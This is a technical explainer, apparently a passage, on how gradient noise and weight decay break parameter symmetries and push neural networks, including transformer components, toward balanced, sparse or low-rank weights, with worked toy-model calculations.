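# How strongly gradient noise and weight decay push trained networks toward balanced, sparse and low-rank solutions

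## Parameter symmetries and how training breaks them

A parameter symmetry of a neural network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Common network designs have many such symmetries. In an idealised form of training, many of them keep some quantity at its initial value. Ordinary training breaks this conservation because it takes steps of finite size, uses random samples of the data and steadily shrinks the weights. A body of theory holds that these effects push the weights of different layers toward equal overall size, neurons toward zero or toward copies of one another, and matrices toward low rank. If the push is strong, trained networks are simpler than their parameter counts suggest, but how strong it is in practice is much less settled.

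### Training in brief

A network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. Neurons form layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and its gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. At each step, gradient descent multiplies each slope by a small number, the learning rate η, and subtracts the result from the weight. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset is slow, so each step usually estimates it from a mini-batch, a small random sample of examples. This method is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The estimate equals the full gradient on average, and its random error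 at each step is called gradient noise. Most training recipes add weight decay, which also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets the strength. Weight decay alone shrinks a weight by a factor of about 2.7 over 1/(ηλ) steps, the decay timescale.

Theorists often simplify training to gradient flow, which follows the gradient of the loss over the full dataset, without weight decay, in steps so small that the weights move along a smooth curve.

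### One function, many weights

The smallest network with a continuous symmetry has two weights, u and w, and computes f(x) = uwx. Multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing w by the same number leaves the product uw unchanged, so (u, w) and (2u, w/2), for example, compute the same function. The pairs with a given nonzero product form a hyperbola, and the loss is constant along it.

The toy model's rescaling symmetry also appears in networks that use ReLU, a common activation function. ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so doubling its input doubles its output. Doubling all the weights coming into a ReLU neuron and halving all the weights going out therefore leaves the network's output unchanged. Every hidden ReLU neuron has its own symmetry of this kind. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), lists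 many more symmetries, including several in the attention layers of transformers. The list may be incomplete, because ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond the familiar ones, and *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) still describes the existence and number of symmetries as open questions.

Points on one hyperbola share a loss but not a gradient. Write G for the slope of the loss with respect to the product uw. The slope with respect to u is then wG, and the slope with respect to w is uG, so under gradient flow

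du/dt = −wG and dw/dt = −uG,

d(u² − w²)/dt = 2u(−wG) − 2w(−uG) = 0.

The data enter only through G, which cancels, so u² − w² keeps its starting value whatever the task. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) proved more generally that the gradient is always perpendicular to the direction in which a symmetry moves the weights. For a rescaling symmetry, this fixes the imbalance, which is the difference between the squared norms (the sums of squares) of the two weight sets. Under gradient flow, a ReLU neuron that starts with large incoming and small outgoing weights therefore finishes exactly as unbalanced as it began.

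### What moves the imbalance

A finite step already breaks the law. Replace u by u − ηwG and w by w − ηuG, multiply out, and

new imbalance = (1 − η²G²) × old imbalance.

Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, uses this identity to analyse finite-step training. If ηG is 0.1, one step removes one per cent of the imbalance. But as the model fits the data, G goes to zero and the factor goes to one, so the imbalance stops shrinking even if some remains. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*, find a similar effect at the "edge of stability", where the loss curves so sharply for the chosen learning rate that the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss. The bouncing shrinks the imbalance, but it stops once the valley is flat enough. With a target product of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, their bound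 allows a final imbalance of nearly 20.

Gradient noise keeps the imbalance shrinking even where the full-data slope G is zero. Each mini-batch replaces G with its own slope, whose average square is G² plus its variance from batch to batch. The noise does not push along the symmetry direction, since every batch gradient is also at right angles to it; it acts only through the squared term. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the resulting rate, which rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. In their simulations of the two-weight model with random inputs and noisy targets, the imbalance stayed constant under noiseless gradient descent and decayed to zero under SGD. It diverged when they instead added artificial noise of equal strength in all directions, so the effect depends on the particular shape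 of mini-batch noise. Hofmann notes that mini-batch noise disappears in a model that fits every training example exactly, so the imbalance stops shrinking there.

Weight decay is simpler. It multiplies both weights by 1 − ηλ, and hence the imbalance by (1 − ηλ)², whatever the data.

Once each side of a neuron has many weights, noise and decay no longer push toward the same solution. Decay drives the imbalance to zero, while noise drives it to the point where the two weight sets receive equally noisy gradients, and their norms can differ there. *Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) derives where the imbalance settles when both act. In a small experiment by Ziyin, Li and Ueda on a two-layer ReLU network with 200 hidden neurons, the noise terms balanced exactly, but the norms balanced only approximately.

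The best check on a realistic network comes from Kunin and colleagues, who trained VGG-16, an image classifier, for 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs. The measured imbalance between two neighbouring layers followed their formula almost perfectly. It fell exponentially to zero when weight decay was strong enough and took a more complicated path otherwise. The match confirms the mechanism, but nobody could have used the formula to predict the final imbalance before training, because it requires the gradients from the run itself.

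### Symmetries that survive, and the traps they create

Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026) show in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* that finite steps generically break continuous symmetries that stretch the weight vector, such as rescaling. Discrete symmetries that only reflect the vector or reorder its entries survive the leading effect of step size.

Some parameter symmetries are discrete, and no conserved quantity comes with them. Exchanging two neurons in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. So does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a neuron, if its activation function is one such as tanh, whose output at −z is minus its output at z.

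Parameter symmetries create regions that training cannot leave. If two neurons have identical incoming weights and identical outgoing weights, every mini-batch gives them identical gradients, so they remain identical for the rest of the run. A neuron whose weights are all zero is also stuck. In the two-weight model, the slopes wG and uG both vanish at u = w = 0, whatever the batch contains. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) calls such regions invariant sets. The vanishing-neuron set exists for any activation function that outputs zero at zero, including ReLU, even though ReLU has no exact sign flip. The paper counts 2,000 invariant sets in which a neuron vanishes and 999,000 in which a pair of neurons coincides for a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons.

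A random start almost never falls inside any of these sets, so the numbers, though impressive, matter little unless training moves the weights toward the sets. Chen and colleagues show that gradient noise can pull the weights into such a set even where moving away would lower the average loss, if the noise is strong enough relative to the curvature. For weight decay, Ziyin (2024), in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, gives a geometric reason. Averaging a weight vector with its mirror image gives a point on the mirror with a smaller norm, so decay pulls toward the mirror. Ziyin also proves that above some level of decay, every minimum of the loss lies on the mirror, but the proof doesn't show that this level is within the range practitioners use.

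### Rank and sparsity

Networks in these sets are equivalent to smaller networks. A neuron with zero weights contributes nothing and can be deleted, and two identical neurons can be replaced by one with doubled outgoing weights.

Sparsity can mean that most of a network's weights are zero, or that only a small share of its neurons is active on any one input, which is called activation sparsity. Every neuron in a network with sparse activations may still be active on some input, so activation sparsity doesn't show that neurons have vanished.

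The weights between two layers form a matrix, which turns an input vector into an output vector and stretches some directions more than others. Its singular values are the stretch factors along a set of perpendicular input directions whose outputs are also perpendicular. The rank of the matrix is the number of nonzero singular values, which equals the number of independent directions its outputs span. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has singular values 5 and 0, so its rank is one. Every output falls on a single line because the second row is twice the first. Identical neurons limit the rank in the same way because they produce identical rows.

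The small singular values of trained matrices are almost never exactly zero, so researchers measure how many singular values make up most of the sum. One such measure is the pseudo-rank, the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95 per cent of the sum.

### Balancing is not collapse

The weight pairs (4, 0.5) and (√2, √2) both compute f(x) = 2x, so no test on inputs and outputs could tell them apart. The imbalance is 15.75 for the first pair and zero for the second. Balancing moves weights along directions that don't change the function, as in going from the first pair to the second.

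Balance still affects the rest of the run. If the loss is ½(uw − 2)², its curvature across the valley floor is u² + w², which is 16.25 at the unbalanced pair and 4 at the balanced one. The balanced network can therefore train stably at a learning rate about four times as large, which may change what it learns later. But balance does not indicate how simple the finished function is.

Collapse is movement into or very near an invariant set. At u = w = 0, the model outputs zero for every input, and gradient training cannot change that. A wide network can lose one neuron this way with little effect, but if it loses most of them, it can represent far fewer functions than its size suggests.

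Weight decay contributes to both, which makes them easy to confuse. The quantity it shrinks splits into two parts:

u² + w² = (|u| − |w|)² + 2|uw|.

Weight decay can remove the squared difference without changing the function. The term 2|uw| depends only on the function, so decay can reduce it only by pulling the product toward zero. A penalty on absolute values is the standard way to obtain exact zeros in linear regression, and Ziyin shows that any mirror symmetry combined with weight decay has an equivalent penalty of this form. But a network can become perfectly balanced while decay barely shrinks the product, because fitting the data pushes the product away from zero more strongly. Balanced layers in a trained model are therefore poor evidence of collapse.

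### Three questions about strength

An argument that runs from broken symmetries to simple solutions needs a yes to each of three questions.

Training may end before gradient noise and weight decay can balance a network. Ziyin, Li and Ueda prove that noise of any strength balances the two-weight model given unlimited time, but weaker noise takes longer. Weight decay can also be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0001, settings that appear in the VGG-16 experiments, the decay timescale is 100,000 steps. Training for 100 passes through the 100,000 images of Tiny ImageNet, in batches of 256, takes about 39,000 steps, so weight decay alone would leave almost half of the original imbalance in place.

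Even a weak push from noise or decay can balance the weights, because the loss is flat along the hyperbola. To collapse a neuron that helps lower the loss, however, noise or decay must overcome the gradients that keep it away from zero. In the two-weight model, with half the squared error as the loss, decay alone pulls the weights to zero only if λ exceeds the absolute value of the average product of input and target. At λ = 0.0001, a very faint correlation in the data is enough to keep both weights nonzero.

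Balancing, by definition, does not change what the network computes. Collapse can, but a low rank or a small neuron in a finished model does not show that it did. The task may have needed no more than that rank, in which case the network lost no capacity it would have used. Weights that are close to an invariant set but not in it can also still move away if training continues on data where doing so lowers the loss.

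## Which symmetries modern transformers keep

Almost all large language models and many vision models are transformers. A transformer passes one vector per token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) through a stack of blocks. Each block computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the path that carries it past a block unchanged is called a skip connection. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks process each token separately. Most of the theory so far concerns simpler networks, and its predictions apply to a transformer only where the transformer has the symmetries they depend on.

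Transformer designs differ in ways that affect which symmetries they keep. GPT-2 and standard vision transformers add position information to the input vectors and use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Llama 2, Meta's family of open language models, encodes position by rotating vectors inside each attention head and uses gated feed-forward units called SwiGLU. It normalises each block's input with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, resembles Llama 2 but normalises the queries and keys inside attention, and normalises each block's output instead of its input.

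### Values and outputs

An attention block contains several heads, each with four weight matrices Q, K, V and O. A head takes the dot product of one token's query Qx and another token's key Ky. A softmax turns these dot products into positive weights that add up to one. The head then averages the values Vy with those weights, multiplies the result by O and adds it to the residual stream.

An attention head's averaging is linear, so it commutes with any invertible matrix S. Replacing the value matrix V by SV and the output matrix O by OS⁻¹ leaves the head's contribution unchanged, because OS⁻¹SV = OV. S can stretch, rotate or mix the head's internal coordinates. For a head with 128 coordinates, S has 16,384 free entries, compared with one free scaling factor for a ReLU neuron.

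Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) showed in *Transformative or Conservative?* that gradient flow in such a head conserves the matrix VVᵀ − OᵀO. The diagonal entries are the imbalances of single coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries compare the overlaps between coordinates. With 128 coordinates, that makes 8,256 separate conserved numbers. Weight decay shrinks them all at the same rate. Once they reach zero, V and O have the same singular values, each the square root of a singular value of OV, so if OV is low-rank, V and O are too. The proof that there are no other conserved quantities covers one attention layer with a single head. With several heads, each obeys the same law, but whether anything else is conserved is an open problem.

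### Queries and keys with rotary encoding

If positions enter only through the input vectors, as in GPT-2, queries and keys have the same symmetry as values and outputs. The attention score is xᵀQᵀKy, so replacing Q with SQ and K with S⁻ᵀK leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix S.

Rotary position encoding removes most of this freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every plane turns at its own speed. For two tokens at distance τ the score becomes

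(Qx)ᵀ R(τ) (Ky),

where R(τ) is the combined rotation. A change of basis S now preserves the scores only if it commutes with R(τ) at every distance. Stretching a plane more in one direction than another fails this test, and so does mixing planes that turn at different speeds. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that what remains is one scale factor and one angle for each plane. A head of size 128 keeps 128 free numbers out of 16,384. If a design leaves some coordinates unrotated, those keep their full freedom among themselves.

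Half of the 128 symmetries are rotations, which don't change any norms and so create no imbalance for gradient noise or weight decay to act on. The other half give one imbalance for each of the 64 planes, equal to the squared norm of the plane's two query rows minus that of its two key rows. The symmetry conserves no other part of QQᵀ − KKᵀ, so weight decay can balance every plane without giving Q and K the same singular values.

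Rotary encoding also changes the kind of collapse to expect. As in the two-weight model, balancing lowers the weight-decay penalty to twice the product of the query and key norms, but here it does so separately for each plane. The penalty therefore favours setting all four rows of a plane to zero, whereas theory that ignores the rotation predicts a loss of rank along arbitrary directions. Setting all four rows to zero gives an invariant set, but zeroing a single coordinate does not, because the rotation mixes that coordinate with its partner and the partner's weights then contribute to its gradient.

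### Normalised queries and keys

If a model applies RMSNorm to its queries, multiplying Q by any positive number has no effect, because the normalisation divides the number out. The same is true of K if the keys are normalised. Gradient flow then conserves the norms of Q and K separately, and nothing pushes the two norms closer together.

Gradient noise has a different effect on such weights. As Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, explain, the gradient is perpendicular to a scale-insensitive weight vector, so by Pythagoras every step lengthens it:

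new squared norm = old squared norm + η² × squared gradient norm.

The weight norm has a finite equilibrium only with weight decay. It settles where the shrinkage from decay cancels the growth from gradient updates, at a level that depends on the training setup.

The argument that weight decay favours low rank also weakens. In the two-weight model, decay penalised the function itself through the term 2|uw|. Here it can shrink Q and K indefinitely without changing the function, so the penalty no longer favours one function over another. Decay may still affect rank by changing the course of training, since a gradient step rotates a small weight vector more than a large one, but showing that would require a different argument.

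Part of the old symmetry remains in the few hundred learned gains that follow query-key normalisation. Within each rotary plane, the query gains can be multiplied by a factor and the key gains divided by it without changing the output. The number of free scales in the weights also depends on which heads are normalised together. If each head is normalised separately, each has its own free scale. OLMo 2 normalises the queries of all heads in a layer together, which leaves one free scale for all of them and another for the keys.

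OLMo 2 applies RMSNorm to the attention block's output, so multiplying all of a layer's value matrices, or all its output matrices, by a common factor does not change the normalised output. The simple penalty argument for a low-rank value-output product therefore fails here too. Each head keeps its change-of-basis symmetry, so balancing still applies.

### Keys and values shared between heads

Many models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix. Every head in a group must then use the same change of basis. The largest Llama 2 model has 64 query heads in 8 groups, with 128 coordinates per head. Morrow (2026) calculates in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* that its query-key weights would have 1,048,576 free directions per layer if every head had its own keys, but have 131,072 with sharing.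 Rotary encoding reduces this to 1,024. The value-output weights keep all 131,072 of their free directions because rotary encoding is not applied to the values.

Sharing a key matrix among query heads also changes what "balanced" means. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, compares the shared key matrix with all the query matrices in its group taken together. In a balanced group of eight, the query heads therefore average one eighth of the key matrix's squared norm. Comparing a single query head with the key matrix would show a large imbalance where the theory predicts none.

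### Feed-forward units

ReLU units keep their rescaling symmetry inside a transformer, but GELU units don't have this symmetry. GELU maps 1 to about 0.84, so exact rescaling would require it to map 2 to about 1.68, but it maps 2 to about 1.95. GELU is close to half its input near zero and close to ReLU for large positive or negative inputs, so rescaling nearly works in those ranges and fails between them. A GELU unit whose weights are all zero still receives zero gradient, so gradient descent cannot change its weights.

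A SwiGLU unit has three weight vectors: g for the gate, u for the linear branch and d for the output. It adds

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x) × d

to the residual stream, where SiLU is a smooth function much like GELU. The result is proportional to both u and d, so multiplying u by any nonzero number and dividing d by it changes nothing. The number may be negative, which gives every unit an exact mirror symmetry that ReLU units lack. The gate vector g has no such freedom. Weight decay should therefore even out the norms of u and d, but the symmetry sets no target for g.

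Two of a unit's three vectors reaching zero is enough to make the unit collapse. The gradient for each vector contains the other two as factors, with the gate vector g entering through SiLU(g·x), which is zero when g is zero. If any two vectors are zero, all three gradients vanish, and only weight decay still changes the unit, by shrinking the third vector toward zero.

Kim notes that in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few expert networks, every SwiGLU or ReLU expert keeps its own symmetry regardless of the routing. State-space blocks, which some models use in place of attention, do not generally keep such a symmetry.

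GPT-2 keeps the full query-key symmetry but has no exact rescaling symmetry in its feed-forward layers. Llama 2 has lost most of the query-key symmetry but has exact rescaling in the linear branches of its feed-forward layers. A result about one design therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other. The symmetries that do exist also hold in practice. In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) rescaled weights in GPT-2, a vision transformer and a Llama-style model with 1.1 billion parameters, and the predictions did not change.

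### Exchanges and the residual stream

Every design keeps permutation symmetry for feed-forward units, whole heads, groups of heads and experts. Rotary planes within a head can't be swapped, because they rotate at different speeds. The trap of identical copies also remains, and sharing keys and values makes it slightly wider for heads, because two query heads in the same group need only the same query and output weights to be identical.

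Skip connections preserve the symmetries inside a block. A block that outputs x + f(x) has the same derivatives with respect to its weights as one that outputs f(x), and Marcotte and colleagues use this to show that both obey the same conservation laws. Symmetries between blocks are different. In a plain chain of layers, doubling one layer's output and halving the weights applied to it leaves the result unchanged. With a skip connection, the next block also receives the outputs of earlier blocks, which have not been doubled, so halving its weights changes the result. For residual ReLU networks common in vision, Marcotte and colleagues prove that no conserved quantity involves only the last matrix of one block and the first matrix of the next. The imbalance between neighbouring layers that matched theory so well in VGG-16, which has no skip connections, therefore has no counterpart between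 the blocks of these networks.

The conditions for an invariant set are much stricter for the channels of the residual stream (the entries of the vectors it carries), because every block reads and writes the same channels. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) proves that relabelling the channels preserves the function when every layer uses the same relabelling. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers with seven matrices each, so a channel vanishes only if one row or column is zero in each of the 560 matrices and in the input and output embeddings. A SwiGLU unit needs only two zero vectors to vanish. Noise or decay acting on one block can't empty a channel that other blocks still use. However, skip connections make collapse inside a block less damaging. If every unit in a block vanishes, the residual stream passes through unchanged, whereas without skip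 connections the signal would be cut off.

In a model that normalises every block's input, multiplying the input embeddings and everything the blocks write to the residual stream by the same number barely changes the model's output. This symmetry is only approximate because RMSNorm includes a small constant to avoid division by zero. *ARO* (2026) shows that rotating the whole stream is a symmetry when RMSNorm has no learned gains. With gains, the matrices that read the stream must also compensate for them.

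At the end of the network, a softmax converts one score per possible next token into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so adding the same vector to every token's output weights has no effect. Marcotte and colleagues show that gradient flow conserves the sum of those weight vectors. The sum is linear in the weights, so finite steps and gradient noise don't change it either, at least under plain SGD. Weight decay can change it, and draws it toward zero unless the model reuses the same weights as input embeddings.

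### Conservation under real optimizers

For the quadratic laws, Marcotte and colleagues bound the drift under SGD by a constant times the squared learning rate times the number of steps. The drift grew with the square of the learning rate, as predicted, in an image classifier tracked for 50 steps and in a transformer trained on film reviews. Fifty steps are too few to show how far the drift goes in a full run.

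Large language models are usually trained with AdamW rather than SGD. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size and applies weight decay separately. Marcotte and colleagues studied a simplified version that uses only the sign of each gradient. In numerical tests, they found no conserved quantity for an attention layer, except in the degenerate case where every matrix is a single number. AdamW therefore changes the imbalance even without gradient noise or weight decay, and not necessarily toward zero. Morrow observed this in a small language model trained on Shakespeare for 5,000 steps. SGD kept the query-key imbalance, QQᵀ − KKᵀ, nearly constant, and SGD with weight decay slowly reduced it. AdamW increased it in some heads and decreased it in others, with the largest changes in the earliest layer.

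Weight settings that compute the same function can still train differently. Kim took a partly trained model with 124 million parameters, rescaled its paired matrices without changing its function, and resumed training. The final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 points worse than in an unedited run. Rebalancing the pairs during training brought it to within 0.02 points of the unedited run. The edit was deliberately severe, so the experiment shows that imbalance can affect training but does not show whether ordinary training produces enough imbalance to do so.

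### Component by component

The predictions below concern the direction in which noise and decay push under SGD.

| Component | Surviving symmetry | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value and output weights | Any invertible change of basis, exact | Decay gives both matrices the same singular values and favours a low-rank product |
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible change of basis, exact | As for values and outputs |
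| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | One scale and one angle per plane, exact | Decay balances each plane and may empty whole planes |
| Queries and keys, normalised | Each insensitive to its own scale, nearly exact; gains can trade scale | Noise enlarges the weights and decay shrinks them, with no pull toward balance |
| Shared keys and values | One change of basis per group, within the limits above | One shared matrix balances against the group's matrices taken together |
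| ReLU units | Rescaling, exact | Decay balances incoming and outgoing weights; units can vanish |
| GELU units | Rescaling only approximate, for very small or large inputs | No exact balancing; units can still vanish |
| SwiGLU units | Rescaling of linear branch and output, exact; none for the gate | Decay balances those two; a unit is stuck once any two of its three vectors are zero |
| Units, heads and experts | Exchange, exact | Identical copies stay identical |
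| Residual stream | Relabelling of channels across the whole network, exact; common scale, approximate | No balancing between neighbouring blocks; channels almost never vanish |
| Output weights before the softmax | Adding one vector to every token's weights, exact | Decay draws their sum to zero; noise has no effect |
| Normalised block outputs (OLMo 2) | Common scale of the values, or of the matrix that writes the output, nearly exact | Decay can shrink these weights without simplifying the function |

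## How fast gradient noise and weight decay balance layers

Surviving symmetries determine which of a network's weights can become balanced, but not how long balancing takes. For plain SGD, we can calculate the speed exactly in the two-weight model f(x) = uwx. The speed depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the size of the mini-batch slopes. With realistic values of these, balancing can take anywhere from hundreds to millions of steps.

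### One step of SGD

Let g be the slope of the mini-batch loss with respect to the product uw. With weight decay, one step of SGD changes the weights to

u′ = (1 − ηλ)u − ηgw and w′ = (1 − ηλ)w − ηgu.

Both squares contain the same cross term, −2η(1 − ηλ)guw, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other:

u′² − w′² = [(1 − ηλ)² − η²g²] × (u² − w²).

This holds for any batch and any learning rate. When ηλ is small, the bracket is approximately 1 − 2ηλ − η²g². Weight decay therefore removes a fraction 2ηλ of the imbalance at each step, and the mini-batch slopes remove a further fraction η²E[g²] on average, where E[g²] is the mean of g² over batches.

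With a learning rate of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a mean squared slope of 0.01, decay removes a fraction 2 × 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.0001 of the imbalance per step, and the slopes remove another 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0001. Either one alone would take 10,000 steps to shrink the imbalance by a factor of 2.7, and together they take 5,000. Decay alone would take 20,000 steps to shrink a single weight by the same factor, twice as long as for the imbalance, because the imbalance is made up of squared weights.

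The mean squared slope has two parts:

E[g²] = G² + V/B,

where G is the full-data slope, V is the variance of the slope from one example to the next, and B is the batch size. Suppose the 0.01 in the example is all noise, from batches of 32. With batches of 256 the noise falls to an eighth, and balancing by noise alone takes 80,000 steps. Balancing by decay still takes 10,000.

Practitioners often raise the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, which changes the comparison. At a learning rate of 0.8 and a batch size of 256, noise and decay each remove 0.0008 of the imbalance per step. Each pass through the data has an eighth as many steps as before, so both remove the same share of the imbalance per pass.

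Lowering the learning rate slows balancing by noise more than balancing by weight decay, because the noise term contains η² and the decay term only η. A tenfold cut, common late in training, makes balancing by decay ten times slower and balancing by noise a hundred times slower if the gradients stay the same size. Most of the balancing by noise therefore happens while the learning rate is high.

All these figures are for SGD without momentum. Momentum adds a fading sum of past gradients to each step, and at small learning rates its usual setting of 0.9 has about the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. If the weight decay enters through the gradient, as it usually does with SGD, then with momentum of 0.9 decay in the example needs about 1,000 steps and noise about 100. Ignoring momentum can make an estimate wrong by one or two orders of magnitude.

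### The law of balance

In a real network, each side of a rescaling symmetry is a set of weights. Let u and w now be vectors, with mini-batch gradients g_u and g_w. Stretching u slightly and shrinking w by the same factor leaves the loss on every batch unchanged, so u·g_u always equals w·g_w. The cross terms cancel again, and

new imbalance = (1 − ηλ)² × old imbalance + η²(‖g_u‖² − ‖g_w‖²).

As with normalised queries, each gradient step adds its squared length to a weight vector's squared norm, so the side with the larger gradients grows relative to the other. Each side's gradient is proportional to the size of the opposite side, so if w is larger than u, u receives larger gradients and the imbalance shrinks.

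Ziyin and colleagues proved a continuous-time version for gradient noise, which they call the law of balance:

d(‖u‖² − ‖w‖²)/dt = −(η/B) × (uᵀC₁u − wᵀC₂w).

One step of SGD advances t by η. The matrices C₁ and C₂ describe how the gradient with respect to the products of entries of u and w varies between examples. The terms uᵀC₁u and wᵀC₂w are the total variances of the gradients with respect to w and u, respectively. For single weights, C₁ and C₂ both reduce to V, and the law gives the same noise term as the one-step rule, η²V/B. The equation has no random term because mini-batch noise has no component along the symmetry direction.

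Ziyin and colleagues also prove that in a two-layer ReLU network with label noise in every direction, C₁ and C₂ have full rank for every neuron that is active on some inputs, so noise acts on all of these neurons. A dead neuron receives no gradient and hence no noise, so only weight decay can change its imbalance.

The continuous-time law leaves out the full-data gradient G, which can matter while a model is still learning. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) calculates the effect of this omission for scale-insensitive weights, such as those for normalised queries. If the full-data gradient and the noise contribute equally to the growth of these weights, their squared norm settles at about twice the value a noise-only formula predicts.

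### Noise equilibria

Gradient noise stops changing the imbalance when both sides receive equally noisy gradients. Ziyin and colleagues' 2024 paper on noise equilibria shows that, apart from degenerate cases, each rescaling curve has exactly one such point, and that the average drift is always toward it.

Multiplying u by c and dividing w by c leaves the function unchanged, but divides the gradient of u by c and multiplies the gradient of w by c. The mean squared gradient of u therefore changes by a factor of 1/c², and that of w by c². As c grows, the first falls and the second rises, so they are equal at only one value of c. If the mean squared gradient of u starts at 16 times that of w, the two are equal at c = 2, where u has doubled and w has halved.

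The theorem covers a wider class that the paper calls exponential symmetries, which includes the change of basis inside attention heads.

The norms at a noise equilibrium can be far apart. Hofmann analyses a model in which a single weight y multiplies a vector x of k weights to match a target vector. Without decay, one step gives

new imbalance = (1 − η²‖z‖²) × old imbalance + η²(‖x‖²‖z‖² − (x·z)²),

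where the imbalance is ‖x‖² − y² and z is the error vector. The last term is zero only if the error is parallel to x. Otherwise it adds imbalance, even to a perfectly balanced model.

Suppose the errors are pure label noise with variance s² in each of the k directions. The gradient of x is yz, with total variance ks²y². The gradient of y is x·z, with variance s²‖x‖². These are equal when ‖x‖² = ky², so with 100 outputs, noise drives the squared norm of x to 100 times that of y. Weight decay drives the same ratio to 1. When both act, it settles at

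‖x‖²/y² = (2λ + ηs²k) / (2λ + ηs²).

With the earlier values, η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and s² = 0.01, the ratio is 50.5. Noise and decay are equally strong here, but the norms are still far from equal. Someone who measured only the norms would conclude that the model had failed to balance, even though it had reached its equilibrium.

The same compromise holds between the layers of a deep ReLU network. In *Neural Thermodynamics*, Ziyin and colleagues show that at equilibrium the difference in mean squared gradient between any two layers is proportional to the difference in their squared norms, and the factor depends on the ratio of weight decay to learning rate. The mean squared gradients are therefore equal when there is no weight decay, while the norms become equal when there is weight decay and the learning rate approaches zero.

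For products of matrices, the condition is stricter than an equality between two numbers. *Learning the identity* (2026), which studies linear networks trained to reproduce their input, derives an equality between two matrices of gradient products for each pair of neighbouring layers. Equal mean squared gradients follow as a special case.

### What the experiments show

Ziyin and colleagues tested the noise equilibrium in a two-layer linear network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 noisy outputs. The theory predicts that two matrices will be equal, and they matched closely after SGD training. Full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights ended more than an order of magnitude away from the predicted solution.

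A second test separated the effects of noise and weight decay. The network had to reproduce 100 inputs, half of which had a larger variance than the rest. Under SGD, the two layers reached equal norms only when all inputs had the same variance. Adding a weight decay of 0.0001 barely changed this, whereas full-batch training with weight decay equalised the norms in every case. Noise therefore had a stronger effect than weight decay in this network, but the task had unusually noisy labels for its size.

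In deeper linear networks trained on MNIST digits, the middle layers converged to the same norm whether or not they started equal. The first and last layers settled at different norms, as predicted, because noise in the inputs and labels affects them directly. The theory's predictions also matched results from a two-layer tanh network after 10,000 steps, and from similar networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU and swish. Tanh and swish don't have an exact rescaling symmetry, so the prediction seems to hold even when the symmetry is only approximate.

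The evidence in *Neural Thermodynamics* is somewhat weaker. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on MNIST images with noisy labels from another network, for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. They also trained four-layer linear and ReLU networks and a small attention model, without weight decay. In each case, the gradients of different layers and neurons moved toward balance. However, they measured balance with an absolute difference, which, unlike a ratio, also falls if all gradients shrink together.

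*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that two-layer and four-layer linear networks that started with unbalanced layers became more balanced during SGD, but never as balanced as networks that started balanced. The paper divides the imbalance by the size of the weights, and this ratio fell mostly because the weights grew. The imbalance itself hardly shrank, because training ended before gradient noise could reduce it much.

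### Noise balance is not flatness

In the two-weight model, the balanced solution is also the flattest, but gradient noise does not always lead to flat solutions. A calculation from *Neural Thermodynamics* shows this for a linear network that must copy two inputs of equal variance to two outputs, where the label noise has variance 1 on one output and 0.01 on the other. The flattest solution has a total curvature of 8, summed over all weight directions, whereas the formula gives about 18.7 at the noise equilibrium.

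The difference comes from the less noisy output, whose first-layer weights receive little noise until the second-layer weight grows. At equilibrium, the second-layer weight is therefore large and the first-layer weight is small. When both outputs are equally noisy, the noise equilibrium has the minimum curvature of 8. Training runs on small linear networks followed the predicted boundary between stable and unstable learning rates, and a ReLU network showed the same trend.

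The two equilibria can also differ in what the hidden layers represent. Ziyin and colleagues prove that at the noise equilibrium, the hidden layers of independently trained deep linear networks agree up to rotation and overall scale, even if the networks are trained on differently transformed versions of the data. The equilibrium set by weight decay lacks this property. In their tests on two-layer ReLU networks, agreement between networks disappeared at large weight decay. Gradient noise can therefore be treated as a form of weight decay in the two-weight model, but not in general.

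### Fast and slow regimes

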